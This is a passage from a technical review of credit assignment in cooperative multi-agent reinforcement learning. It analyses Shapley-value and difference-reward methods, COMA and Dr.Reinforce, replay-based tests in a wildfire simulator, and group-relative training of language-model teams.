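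Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, prove more generally that Shapley shares of one reward are marginal contributions to a second reward. In the three-site problem, the second reward is 15 instead of 10 for two agents at A, 6 instead of 4 for two at B, and 6 instead of 12 for two at C. An agent that joins another at A contributes 15 − 10 = 5 to this reward, which is its Shapley value. Agents trained on Shapley credit are in effect maximising the second reward, which is highest when both are at A.

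Shapley credit can still be useful early in training because it may be less noisy. When both agents choose between A and B at random, its average variance is 3.6, compared with 14.5 for the team reward and 12.25 for the aristocrat utility. It also correctly favours A then, since a teammate that chooses at random leaves A uncovered half the time. But once the teammate chooses A more than five times in seven, B is better for the team, and Shapley credit still favours A. This fits Wolpert and Tumer's advice to put more weight on factoredness as agents approach an equilibrium.

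### What the convergence claims assume

For SQDDPG, Wang and colleagues claim that the team reaches its best reward if each agent maximises its own Shapley value. They assume a "convex game", in which separate coalitions never lose by merging:

v(C ∪ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D), if C and D have no members in common

Two agents at A violate this condition because each would earn 10 alone, but they also earn only 10 together. The condition fails even if each coalition chooses its best actions, since the pair can earn only 14. The assumption excludes this case and many others in which agents can do each other's work. For example, if two rovers can each observe the only point of interest, the second adds nothing.

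The claim can fail even when the condition holds. Suppose one agent can earn a reward of 5 alone or join a teammate on a task that needs both of them and yields 6, while the teammate can earn nothing alone. Merging never lowers the total reward here. The first agent's Shapley value is 5 if it works alone and 3 if it joins the teammate, so it works alone and the team earns 5 instead of 6. *Shapley Q-value* assumes that the agents can maximise their credits separately, which is wrong when one agent's action changes another's credit.

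Wang and colleagues concede that convexity can't be guaranteed in applications, and instead claim convergence to a local maximum. This assumes that a small improvement in an agent's own credit also improves the team reward. In the example, the first agent increases its credit by joining the teammate less often, which lowers the team reward.

SHAQ's theory excludes this example too. Besides the condition on merging, Wang and colleagues assume that the same policy maximises an agent's contribution to every coalition. In the example, working alone is best if the agent arrives first, but the joint task is best if the teammate is already there. The assumption removes much of the difficulty of teamwork, since it means an agent's best policy can't depend on who else takes part.

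Without these assumptions, SHAQ's credits can add up to the best possible reward even though the agents don't achieve it. In the three-site problem, each agent's highest credit is 7, for going to A. These add up to 14, the team's maximum, but both agents go to A and earn 10. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a similar gap, where treating a team as a single planner preserves the best achievable value but loses the information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select.

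Both papers also claim that Shapley credit is stable, meaning that no coalition could earn more by leaving than its members receive in the full team. This requires a stronger condition than the one they state:

v(C ∪ D) + v(C ∩ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D), for all coalitions C and D

Suppose any two of three agents can earn 8 together, all three can earn 10, and one alone earns nothing. Merging groups never lowers their total earnings, but each agent's Shapley value is 3.33, so any two receive 6.67 between them and would gain by leaving to earn 8. SHAQ's proof of stability uses a stronger condition than merging without loss. Such stability matters little when the designer controls every agent and none can leave.

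Later work keeps similar restrictions. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) bases its stability claim on convex games. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) still assume that merging coalitions never lowers their total value. However, they avoid computing coalition values and instead give each agent the team reward minus the part that the other agents' value predictions account for.

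### Adding up or ranking correctly

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues studied the trade-off between Shapley shares and difference rewards for agents that choose among shared resources, such as roads or network links. Shapley shares always add up to the total and guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but they may require exponentially many calculations. Difference rewards need only two evaluations per agent and guarantee that the best joint action is an equilibrium, but they may not add up to the total. They also proved that any rule that adds up and guarantees an equilibrium in all such games must be a version of the Shapley value, possibly one that weights agents differently.

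Agents may not find a good equilibrium even when one exists. In the three-site problem, the difference reward has equilibria at 14 and 12, while Shapley credit has only one, at 10. In other problems, Shapley credit provides the better worst-case guarantee. *Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) compares each rule's worst equilibrium with the best outcome. For one setting of the cost function, an optimal rule improved this ratio by a factor of 1.17 over Shapley shares and 1.45 over difference rewards.

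Efficiency, the requirement that credits add up to the total, is essential when agents are splitting a real bill. When a designer trains software agents, credit is only a number used in training, so the total can be anything. SQDDPG and SHAQ still need their credits to add up, because the sum is the only thing they can compare with the observed team reward. A method with a separate critic, such as COMA, doesn't have this constraint. Wang and colleagues report that dropping efficiency improved performance in some of their experiments.

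Shapley-based methods can also end up using the difference reward, because evaluating coalitions takes so much computation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which trains teams of language models, approximates each agent's Shapley value by removing only that agent. For two agents at site A, this approximation would give each of them 0 instead of 5.

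## Actions whose effects come later, 1999 to 2026

Suppose a task has two steps. The team earns nothing in the first step, but the agent's action in that step takes the team to state X or state Y. In X, the team earns 10 whatever the agent does next. In Y, the team earns 6 if the agent acts and 0 if the agent does nothing. The agent should therefore choose the action that leads to X.

A difference reward at each step, with doing nothing as the default action, leads the agent to Y. In X the team earns 10 whether or not the agent acts, so the two differences add up to 0. In Y they add up to 6. An agent that maximises this sum goes to Y and acts, so the team earns 6 instead of 10. Each difference is factored for its own step, because the action at that step can't change the amount subtracted. But the first action determines whether the second difference subtracts 10 or 0. Tumer and Agogino (2004)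 described the general problem that rewards that produce collaboration in one time step may result in poor collaboration later.

### Clamping everything the agent affects

The NASA group's early work already contained an answer. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, treat the history of a system as a table with one entry for each agent at each time. An agent's effect set consists of all the entries that would change if the agent started differently, including its teammates' later entries. The agent's credit is

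G(actual history) − G(history with the effect set clamped)

where clamping overwrites every entry in the set with a fixed value. The agent can't affect any of the remaining entries, so the subtracted term is the same whatever the agent does. The credit is therefore factored over the whole episode.

In the example, the effect set includes the state the team reaches and the agent's second action. If the clamped history is worth c, the agent's credit is 10 − c for going to X and 6 − c for going to Y and acting, so the credit for X is 4 higher whatever the value of c. A designer with a simulator could instead rerun the whole episode without the agent. If the team would reach X on its own, the agent's credit is 0 for X and −4 for Y, which also correctly ranks X above Y.

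Clamping doesn't need the simulator. The designer edits the record and evaluates G again, as with a single clamped action, but now also needs an estimate of the effect set. Wolpert and Tumer define the effect set for an agent at a single time, so each decision can have its own credit. They call groups of agents with nearly the same effect set subworlds, and the agents in a subworld can share one credit.

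Estimating the effect set is harder. Tumer and Wolpert say that in practice a designer can often identify only its most prominent part. They also deliberately leave out entries that the agent affects only slightly, which reduces noise but means the credit is not quite factored. In the bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer assumed that an agent affects only its own later actions. This assumption is reasonable for a bar with many visitors, but not for the agents that copied a leader.

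A large effect set also removes the main benefit of a difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues show that clamping improves learnability most when the effect set is a small part of the system. If an early action affects nearly everything that follows, clamping overwrites nearly the whole history. The subtracted term is then almost constant, so the credit is about as noisy as the team reward.

Another approach combined difference rewards with an algorithm designed for delayed rewards. Agogino notes in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* that researchers traditionally treated assigning credit over time and assigning it among agents as different problems. In 2006, *QUICR-Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* addressed both by using counterfactual rewards in Q-learning, a standard method that passes the value of later rewards back to earlier actions.

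### Dr.Reinforce

COMA deals with later effects through its critic, which predicts the whole return. But a return is hard to predict. The critic trains partly on its own predictions, and its targets move as the policies change. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Difference rewards policy gradients*, proposed applying the counterfactual to the reward at each step instead. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, calculates an aristocrat utility from the reward function R:

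D = R(s, z) − Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) · R(s, a, z₋ᵢ)

It then adds up these differences from the current step t to the end of the episode, and uses the sum in place of the return in REINFORCE:

credit at step t = Dₜ + γ · Dₜ₊₁ + γ² · Dₜ₊₂ + …

If nobody knows the reward function, a second version called Dr.ReinforceR trains a network R̂ to predict it. After each step, training reduces the squared error

½ · (r − R̂(s, z))²

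where r is the reward the team received. This is ordinary regression with a fixed target, because the reward for a joint action in a given state doesn't depend on the agents' policies. The network still has to cover as many joint actions as COMA's critic does. The baseline needs one evaluation of the network for each of the agent's own actions, whereas COMA's critic gives all the values for its baseline in a single pass.

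Castellini and colleagues claim that the subtracted terms act as a baseline that leaves the average update unchanged, and base their proof of convergence to a local optimum on this claim. The claim is correct for a single decision but generally fails over several steps.

To see why, fix the state and the teammates' actions at any later step. The agent draws its action there from its own policy, so the average of D is

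Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) · R(s, a, z₋ᵢ) − Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) · R(s, a, z₋ᵢ) = 0

This is true in every state, however the agent reached it, so the later differences average to zero, and on average the credit for an action at step t is Dₜ alone. The later differences add noise to the update, but its average is the same as if the agent were maximizing only the current step's reward.

The published proof goes wrong when it moves the gradient outside a sum over the agent's current actions. This step is valid only if the rest of the expression doesn't depend on the current action, but it includes the probabilities of later states, which do. The preprint, *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020), takes the same step without writing out the later states. The journal version acknowledges that the argument fails when agents see only part of the environment, because their later histories depend on their current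 actions. The same objection applies when agents see the whole environment, because later states also depend on their current actions.

The table compares the credits for the first action in the two-step example, assuming that the agent always acts in Y. For COMA, it also assumes an accurate critic and an agent that is equally likely to choose X or Y.

| Credit for the first action | Leads to X | Leads to Y |
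|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 10 | 6 |
| Summed differences, default "do nothing" | 0 | 6 |
| Summed aristocrat differences | 0 | 0 |
| Team reward minus reward with the agent absent throughout | 0 | −4 |
| COMA | 2 | −2 |

Dr.Reinforce gives the agent no reason to prefer X, but COMA does, because its critic assigns the first action a value of 10 if it leads to X and 6 if it leads to Y.

With a learned reward network, the later differences equal the network's errors on average. If the network always predicted zero, the method would reduce to ordinary REINFORCE, which takes later rewards into account. As the network becomes more accurate, information about later rewards disappears from the average update.

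Castellini and colleagues suggest three remedies for agents with a partial view. The first replaces the agent's policy in the baseline with a fixed one, and the second uses the policy's probabilities from the current step throughout. Both still subtract amounts that depend on later states. If the fixed policy is to do nothing, the first remedy gives the wrong order in the table. The third, potential-based shaping such as Devlin and colleagues' CaP, doesn't have this problem. A simpler repair would be to keep the full return and subtract only the current step's baseline. This keeps the average update correct but doesn't remove the noise from later rewards.

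### What the experiments with Dr.Reinforce measured

Castellini and colleagues tested teams of 3, 5 and 8 agents on a 10-by-10 grid, with 30 runs per setting. In the rover task, the reward depended on how far each landmark was from the nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. Both versions of Dr.Reinforce beat COMA at every team size, and the learned version generally matched the exact one. Their lead over COMA was wide with 3 agents but shrank as the team grew, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the method scales much better with the number of agents.

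In the second task, the team earned a reward whenever a predator was within one square of a randomly moving prey. COMA did extremely poorly. Ordinary REINFORCE with the shared reward did almost as well as Dr.Reinforce, even in larger teams, so difference rewards helped little in this task. For both tasks, Castellini and colleagues chose the learning rates with 3 agents and reused them with 5 and 8, which may have hurt some methods in the larger teams.

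The reward network's predictions were accurate both in situations the agents had met and in randomly chosen ones. COMA's critic had larger errors, and in the rover task some exceeded the whole range of true values. In a separate test, symmetrical random noise in the rewards mostly cancelled out of the difference reward, but replacing some rewards with zero distorted it, especially in the rover task.

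These results are good evidence that rewards are easier to learn than returns, but weak evidence about delayed effects. A rover that moves towards an uncovered landmark raises the team reward immediately, so maximizing only the current step's reward may be enough in this task.

StarCraft II is a better test of delayed effects. The exact version couldn't run because the game doesn't provide rewards for actions the agents didn't take. The learned version, Dr.ReinforceR, earned higher returns than COMA on several maps with mixed units and did well on a map with 25 marines a side. But COMA did well on one map where Dr.ReinforceR did not. Castellini and colleagues suspect that Dr.ReinforceR's agents learned to take the most rewarding action at each step, such as hitting an enemy whenever possible, and so never discovered how to win. On some harder maps, the agents also won few games despite high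 returns. Both results are what one would expect from the derivation, though they could have other causes.

### Separating skill from luck in hindsight

Some information about the future can safely go into a baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a girl who plays soccer with strangers, makes mistakes and wins because a teammate is excellent. Before the match, she could expect to win half the time. With an ordinary baseline, the win therefore counts as better than expected, and everything she did is reinforced, including her mistakes. If the baseline includes the teammate's strength, which became clear only during the match, the win is expected and she gets little credit for it.

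This baseline is fair because the girl's play did not make her teammate strong. In general, let Φ be any information that becomes available after the action. The baseline V(s, Φ) leaves the average update unchanged if the action is independent of Φ in any given situation s. Mesnard and colleagues also prove that

E[(R − V(s, Φ))²] ≤ E[(R − V(s))²]

where R is the return, so the advantage estimate is never noisier than without the extra information. COMA's baseline satisfies the condition, since it uses only what teammates do at the same moment. Dr.Reinforce's summed baseline violates it by using later states that the agent helped to bring about.

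If Φ does depend on the action, multiplying the baseline by

π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ)

restores the correct average. The denominator is the probability that the agent took action a, judged with hindsight. The correction can add noise of its own, however, so Mesnard and colleagues prefer to train a network to extract information that is useful for predicting the return but doesn't reveal the action.

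### Shapley values for one agent's actions over time

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) use a simulator to separate skill from luck. They apply the Shapley value to a single agent, treating its action at each step as a player, so an episode of 100 steps has 100 players.

To evaluate a coalition of time steps, the method replays a recorded episode and draws new actions at those steps from a baseline policy, usually the agent's current one. As long as the replay matches the recorded state and action, it reuses the recorded reward and next state. Once they differ, the simulator draws new ones. The coalition's value is

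f(coalition) = recorded return − return of the replay

and each action's credit is its Shapley value in this game. In the two-step example, the first action receives 2 if it leads to X and −2 if it leads to Y, the same as with COMA. The method doesn't evaluate all the coalitions. It samples one or a few per episode, favouring very small and very large ones, and uses each replay to update the credits for every time step.

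The credits add up to the recorded return minus the return of a replay with every action redrawn, by the efficiency axiom. That replay is independent of the action the agent took in any given state, so subtracting its return doesn't change the average update. Li and colleagues conclude that training each action on its own credit gives the same average update as training every action on the full return, but their proof covers only the sum of the credits.

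In a small example of this gap, a two-step task gives a reward of 1 only if both actions are right. Each action is right half the time, and the agent sees whether the first was right before choosing the second. If each action trains on its own credit, the second action's average update has the right direction but only three quarters of the proper size. This is because half of the second action's credit comes from comparisons that also redraw the first action, and the second action matters less when the first may be wrong.

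Li and colleagues also state that the redistributed rewards have the same best policy as the original task. But when the baseline is the agent's own policy, the recorded episode and the fully redrawn one have the same average return, so the total credit averages zero for every policy. It can be higher on average for a better policy only if the baseline stays fixed while the policy changes.

The experiments used small tasks designed to make credit assignment over time difficult. In one, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and every reward had noise with a standard deviation of 10. PPO with the new credit learned the right action in all of 1,000 runs, compared with about 58 per cent for REINFORCE and 5 per cent for ordinary PPO. It needed a quarter as many episodes as ordinary PPO but half as many simulated steps, because each episode also required a replay.

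Another task lasted 100 steps and began with a choice between two branches. The last action determined the reward in one branch, and a coin flip determined it in the other. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new credit or better. With a noise level of 3, the new credit performed best in 50 runs, and ordinary PPO and REINFORCE failed. One hindsight method failed even without noise because both branches ended with the same observation.

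In a third task, the agent had to choose correctly up to 25 times in a row while resisting a smaller immediate reward. Every run started with one successful episode in memory, so the agent did not have to find the solution by chance. The new credit was the only method that worked beyond 10 steps, but it needed a replay scheme that favoured episodes with high-impact actions. The method needed fewer episodes but not less total simulation, because it ran 16 counterfactual replays per episode. Its performance fell in the longest tasks, because redrawing several actions usually broke the successful sequence.

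The replays don't always remove luck. Li and colleagues describe a one-step task in which the action adds 0 or 1 to the reward and a coin flip adds 0 or 100. If the coin flip stayed the same, comparing the two actions would give a difference of exactly 1. But their simulation draws a new coin flip whenever the action changes, so a single comparison can give 101 or −99. Averaging over many replays still gives the correct difference.

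The choice of baseline policy changes the credit, as the choice of default action does. Li and colleagues calculated credits for an agent that fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached a goal in 13 steps. When the baseline was random behaviour, nearly every step received similar credit. When the baseline was a policy that headed straight for the goal and ignored walls, the steps after the door received almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway.

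*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most methods for spreading a delayed reward over time assume a single agent. Its method, TAR², divides the reward among both time steps and agents. Li and colleagues' approach could in principle do the same by treating each action by each agent as a separate player, which would mean 320 players for five agents with 64 turns each. Their approach would still need an environment that can return to an earlier state and continue with different actions.

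## Testing learned credit against benchmarks and replay, 2021 to 2026

For several years, researchers tested the counterfactual predictions of COMA's critic only indirectly, by comparing COMA-trained agents with agents trained by other methods.

### COMA's record in benchmarks

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, tuning each algorithm separately for each type of task. COMA had one of the lowest scores in most tasks and was competitive in only one of the five StarCraft tasks. The most informative comparison is with MAA2C, which also trains policies with a central critic, but its critic predicts the return from the situation alone. Foerster and colleagues had found that a method of this kind did somewhat worse than COMA, but here MAA2C scored higher in all 19 tasks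 other than the simple matrix games, where the two were about equal. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAA2C scored 32.5 and COMA 1.2.

Papoudakis and colleagues found very high variance in COMA's counterfactual advantage, despite the baseline. They suspect critics that take every agent's observations and actions as input need more frequent rewards than the warehouse provides.

The methods that overtook COMA don't calculate counterfactuals. MAPPO trains the policies with PPO and a central critic that predicts the return from the situation, so in its basic form every agent receives the same advantage. PPO limits how much the policy can change at a time, so MAPPO can safely make several updates from the same batch of experience.

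Value factorisation trains each agent to predict a value for each of its own actions, and fits a combination of these values to the team's return. VDN adds the values up, while QMIX combines them with a network whose output never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can choose its own highest-valued action. Amato notes that this should fail when an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. For example, QMIX can't represent the three-site problem exactly, because B is better than A if the teammate is at A and worse if the teammate is at B.

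QMIX outperformed both VDN and COMA on StarCraft in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Yu, Velu and colleagues found in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) that MAPPO did at least as well as QMIX on most StarCraft maps. In six football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts and QMIX in 3 to 16 per cent. However, QMIX generally did better than MAPPO on the randomised maps of *SMACv2* (2022). MAPPO's central critic added little on those maps, since MAPPO performed almost identically to independent PPO, whose critic receives only one agent's information.

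COMA's results did not improve in later comparisons. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms on cooperative tasks without opponents. COMA scored 0.2 in a cooking task where MAA2C scored 287, though it was competitive when agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. The study used default settings for COMA, so tuning might have helped. In *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), eight algorithms played against one another, and DOP, which combines policy gradients with value factorisation, performed best. COMA outscored QMIX and MAPPO in some groups of tasks in *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), but the agents there have partly conflicting interests.

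These benchmarks compare whole algorithms, so COMA may have done badly because its credit was wrong or because its training algorithm made poorer use of the data. To separate these explanations, researchers need to train the same learner with different kinds of credit and check the critic's credit against known correct values.

### A wildfire that can start again from any moment

Moghaddasi (2026) built the FLARE simulator for *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Fire starts in a random 5-by-5 block of cells on a 64-by-64 grid and spreads partly by chance for up to 100 steps. Four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain it. Each of the eight agents has 20 actions, which combine five moves (including staying put) with four suppression choices: do nothing, use its main tool, wet one cell, or clear half the fuel from one cell. The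 main tool is a firebreak for ground crews and a water drop for aircraft.

Each agent sees the 21 by 21 cells around it and a coarse summary of the whole fire, but not its teammates' positions. An aircraft may not drop water within one cell of a ground crew, so agents can obstruct one another. The team reward is the negative of the burning added at each step. The final burn score is each cell's burning time, capped and then averaged over the map, so lower is better.

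FLARE can save a moment completely, including the state of its random number generator, and replay it with a different action. (Teams of language models can do something similar by restarting from saved text.) The replay can use the same random events as the original, a technique called common random numbers. It is useful because the variance of a difference between two returns is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 · Cov(X, Y)

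Suppose two returns each have a variance of 100. Their difference has a variance of 200 if their random events are independent, but only 2 if they share those events and have a correlation of 0.99.

Moghaddasi measured the benefit of shared random events at 32 saved moments by removing one agent's suppression and replaying a single step. The variance of the agent's credit was 934 times as large with independent events as with shared ones (95 per cent interval 675 to 1,416), so a designer would need about 934 times as many replays for the same precision. The ratio is 677 when agents whose suppression had no effect are excluded. With independent events, 46.9 per cent of the credits were negative, although suppression in FLARE can never increase burning in the same step.

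*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains that sharing random events leaves the average credit correct, provided each replay still follows the right probabilities for its own action. According to *Look Back* (2026), sharing them also removes luck that a baseline based on the current situation can't. But an environment's probabilities don't determine what would have happened under the same luck. Two simulators with identical probabilities can use their random numbers differently and so give different results for a single replay, though the average is the same.

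### Four kinds of credit for the same learner

Moghaddasi trained teams with PPO on four kinds of credit:

- **Shared reward:** every agent receives the team reward.
- **Local reward:** each agent receives a reward for the number of cells it treats on or next to burning cells.
- **Difference reward:** FLARE replays the step without the agent's suppression, and the agent's credit is the burning it prevented.
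- **Learned credit:** a critic in the style of COMA supplies the advantage. Its input includes the fire, the teammates' actions, and the agents' positions and water supplies.

An agent gets no difference reward for repeating a teammate's treatment of the same cells, whereas both agents get the local reward. A move alone earns no difference reward, but PPO adds up rewards from later steps, so an agent still learns to approach the fire. An agent gets no difference reward for fire that its firebreak stops several steps later. As in the two-step example, adding up differences could also make agents prefer situations where they are needed, such as a larger fire. The burn scores suggest that this was not a serious problem here.

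Each kind of credit had eight training runs of about 3 million agent steps, with matching random seeds. Moghaddasi then tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The table shows the average of the middle four of the eight scores.

| Credit | Burn score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 19.1 to 22.8 |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 24.0 to 25.8 |
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 26.1 to 26.9 |
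| Learned credit | 27.0% | 26.6 to 27.4 |

The difference reward beat each of the other three in all eight pairs of runs with the same seed. Its lead over the shared reward was 5.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 7.7). The local reward achieved about a third of this gain, so rewarding agents for what their work prevented helped much more than rewarding them for working near the fire. Learned credit was on average 0.4 points worse than the shared reward (90 per cent interval 0.1 to 0.7), which is within the 1-point margin that Moghaddasi had chosen in advance as negligible.

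Ground crews had unlimited water in these runs, but the difference reward kept its advantage when they had to refill and could also start firebreaks from burned ground. The burn score was then 11.3 per cent with the difference reward, 17.5 with the local reward and 21.2 with the shared reward. But in tests under an earlier version of the rules, a scripted strategy that could see the whole fire beat the agents in two of five scenarios.

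The result for learned credit is complicated because the training code limited each action's raw score to between −10 and 10 before converting the scores into probabilities. If all 20 scores are outside these limits, small changes to them have no effect, and the policy stops learning. This happened to four of the eight teams trained on learned credit. Two of those four always chose the same action and had identical scores on every fire.

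Moghaddasi therefore removed the limits and retrained the teams. Learned credit scored 27.3 per cent, compared with 26.6 for the shared reward and 19.3 for the difference reward in the same round of training. Training the critic on the replayed results of some actions the agents had not taken improved its score to 26.9, but learned credit still did worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs. Giving the critic a separate output layer for each type of agent made no difference in a trial with three seeds. None of 12 other critic settings, tested under the earlier rules, beat the shared reward either. The frozen policies therefore do not fully explain why learned credit failed.

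### Comparing the critic's credit with replay

Castellini and colleagues had already checked the values that COMA's critic predicts, and Moghaddasi checked the credit computed from them. The test covered four critics whose teams had not stopped learning, with eight saved moments from different fires for each critic. At each moment, FLARE tried each agent's 20 actions, replaying each one 16 times to the end of the fire, for a total of 20,480 replays per critic. Teammates' actions stayed fixed at the saved moment, and afterwards every agent responded to what it observed. FLARE used the same random events for all 20 actions. Moghaddasi then calculated each action's replay credit with COMA's formula, using the average returns from these replays instead of the critic's predictions.

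The table shows typical (root-mean-square) sizes in thousandths of a unit of reward. R² is the share of the variation in returns that the critic's predictions explain.

| Training run | R² for returns | Error in predicted return | Error in credit | Size of replay credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 11.7 | 1.26 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 15.9 | 1.79 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 11.6 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 13.4 | 2.09 | 0.17 |

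The critics predicted returns well, and much of their error cancelled out in the credit calculation, as intended in COMA, leaving errors in credit six to ten times smaller than those in predicted return. But the credit measured by replay was much smaller than even these errors, so giving every action a credit of zero would have produced an error 9 to 16 times smaller than the critics' error in credit.

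This understates the problem because noise in the replays inflates the replay credit. Earlier in the fire, with 64 replays per action, the critics' credit was 20 to 42 times too large.

The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though each critic received the agent's identity and type. The typical rank correlation between two agents was 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. Untrained critics gave equally similar rankings, so training had not taught them to distinguish the agents. When Moghaddasi combined separate output layers with replayed results, the correlation fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, but the teams still did no better than with the shared reward.

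In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, none of the 20 actions changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays, yet the critic gave the actions different amounts of credit. Most of these cases came late in the fire, when there was little left to influence.

### Why good predictions can give bad credit

Suppose the returns have a variance of 100, and one agent's choice of action accounts for only 1 of it. A critic with an R² of 0.95 leaves an error variance of 5, five times the variance of the credit it is supposed to measure. A critic that ignored the agent's action but predicted everything else perfectly would have an R² of 0.99. A high R² therefore shows that the critic tracks the state of the fire, which affects the return far more than any single action does.

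Errors common to all of an agent's actions would cancel, but the training data do little to ensure that the errors are common. After each step, the critic learns from the return that followed the action taken, and receives no result for the other 19. Suppose the teammate in the three-site problem is at A and the first agent, which chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, has so far tried only A. A critic that predicts 10 for A fits the data perfectly, whatever it predicts for B. The credit for A is

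10 − (0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · Q(B)) = 1 − 0.1 · Q(B)

If the critic correctly predicts 14 for B, the credit for A is −0.4. If it predicts 4, the credit is +0.6, and the agent learns to choose A more often. Moghaddasi proves more generally that adding any amount λ to the value of an untaken action with probability p leaves the fit to the data unchanged, but changes the credit of the action taken by −pλ.

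The proof assumes a critic that can give each combination of situation and actions its own value. A neural network generalises from similar cases, so its predictions for untaken actions are not arbitrary, but it has to generalise far beyond the cases it has seen. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, and a fire rarely reaches the same state twice.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) describes the same problem, called extrapolation error, in agents that learn from a fixed set of data. *For SALE* (2023) explains that researchers don't usually consider it a problem for agents that keep acting, because these agents collect data on the actions they choose. If the agent in the example eventually tries B, it will discover the mistake. However, COMA's baseline uses predictions for every action at every step, including actions the agent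 rarely takes. Rare actions have little weight in the baseline, but even a small error matters when the true credit is smaller than the error.

The attempted repairs test this explanation only to a limited extent. Supplying data on untaken actions lowered the burn score by 0.4 points, less than expected if missing data were the main problem. But at each update, the critic received replayed results for only 4 of the 19 untaken actions at 128 randomly chosen agent steps. Each replay covered a single step, so the critic still had to predict everything that followed. Moghaddasi has not yet tested critics trained on longer replays.

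MAPPO's critic does not take actions as input, so it can't directly compare them. *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) instead calculates a counterfactual advantage from the one-step reward and this critic's value for the situation that follows. According to the paper, a stable critic may give nearly the same value to the situations that different actions lead to. The signal then becomes too small, whereas the credit in FLARE was too large.

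### The unresolved order of the actions

Credit that is too large does not necessarily harm learning. PPO rescales the advantages in every batch, so multiplying all the credits by 20 would leave the updates unchanged. Learning depends more on whether better actions receive more credit than worse ones, and the replays were too noisy to show whether they did.

The critics' rankings had almost no correlation with the replay rankings (−0.04 to 0.07), but this is weak evidence against the critics because the replay results were themselves inconsistent. When Moghaddasi split the 16 replays into two halves and compared the credits from each, the similarity ranged from −0.45 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. Moghaddasi also ran 256 replays per action for one critic, but even these did not reach the precision set in advance for judging the order.

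Common random numbers work much better over one step than over a whole fire. This is probably because changing one agent's action also changes what its teammates see and do, so the same random events soon affect two different fires. The one-step difference reward avoids this noise but leaves out later effects.

It is therefore well established that these critics got the size of the credit wrong, but not that a wrong order caused their teams to learn badly. The evidence comes from one simulator and one learning algorithm. The learned credit used COMA's formula inside PPO, not the original COMA algorithm. The four critics came only from teams that had not frozen, but ten critics trained under FLARE's earlier rules, some of them from frozen teams, also had larger errors than a credit of zero would have had.

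## Language-model teams: credit by removing an agent, 2025 to 2026

In the wildfire simulator, each agent had 20 actions, and a critic could score all of them. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) treats all the text a language model writes in one turn as a single action. A designer can sample a few alternatives to a message but can't list them all, and so can't compute COMA's average over every possible action.

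The agents also take turns. One writes a plan, the next reads it and writes an answer, and a verifier gives the team a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. The usual difference reward doesn't work here, because if the designer deletes the plan but keeps the later messages fixed, the final answer stays the same and the planner's credit is always 0. To measure the planner's contribution, the designer has to rerun the later agents without the plan.

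### One score for every agent

Most of this work builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeekMath model in 2024. PPO needs a critic, and for language models the critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. GRPO does without one. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is

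A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +1.73 and the others −0.58. The update then limits how far the policy can move, as PPO does. If all the answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

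Multi-Agent GRPO (MAGRPO), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025 for writing and coding tasks, applies the same formula to whole team runs. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), the group consists of joint runs, the reward is for the whole team, and every agent's update uses the same advantage. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the scheme for agents that each produce several messages in a run. Every message gets the run's score, regardless of which agent wrote it.

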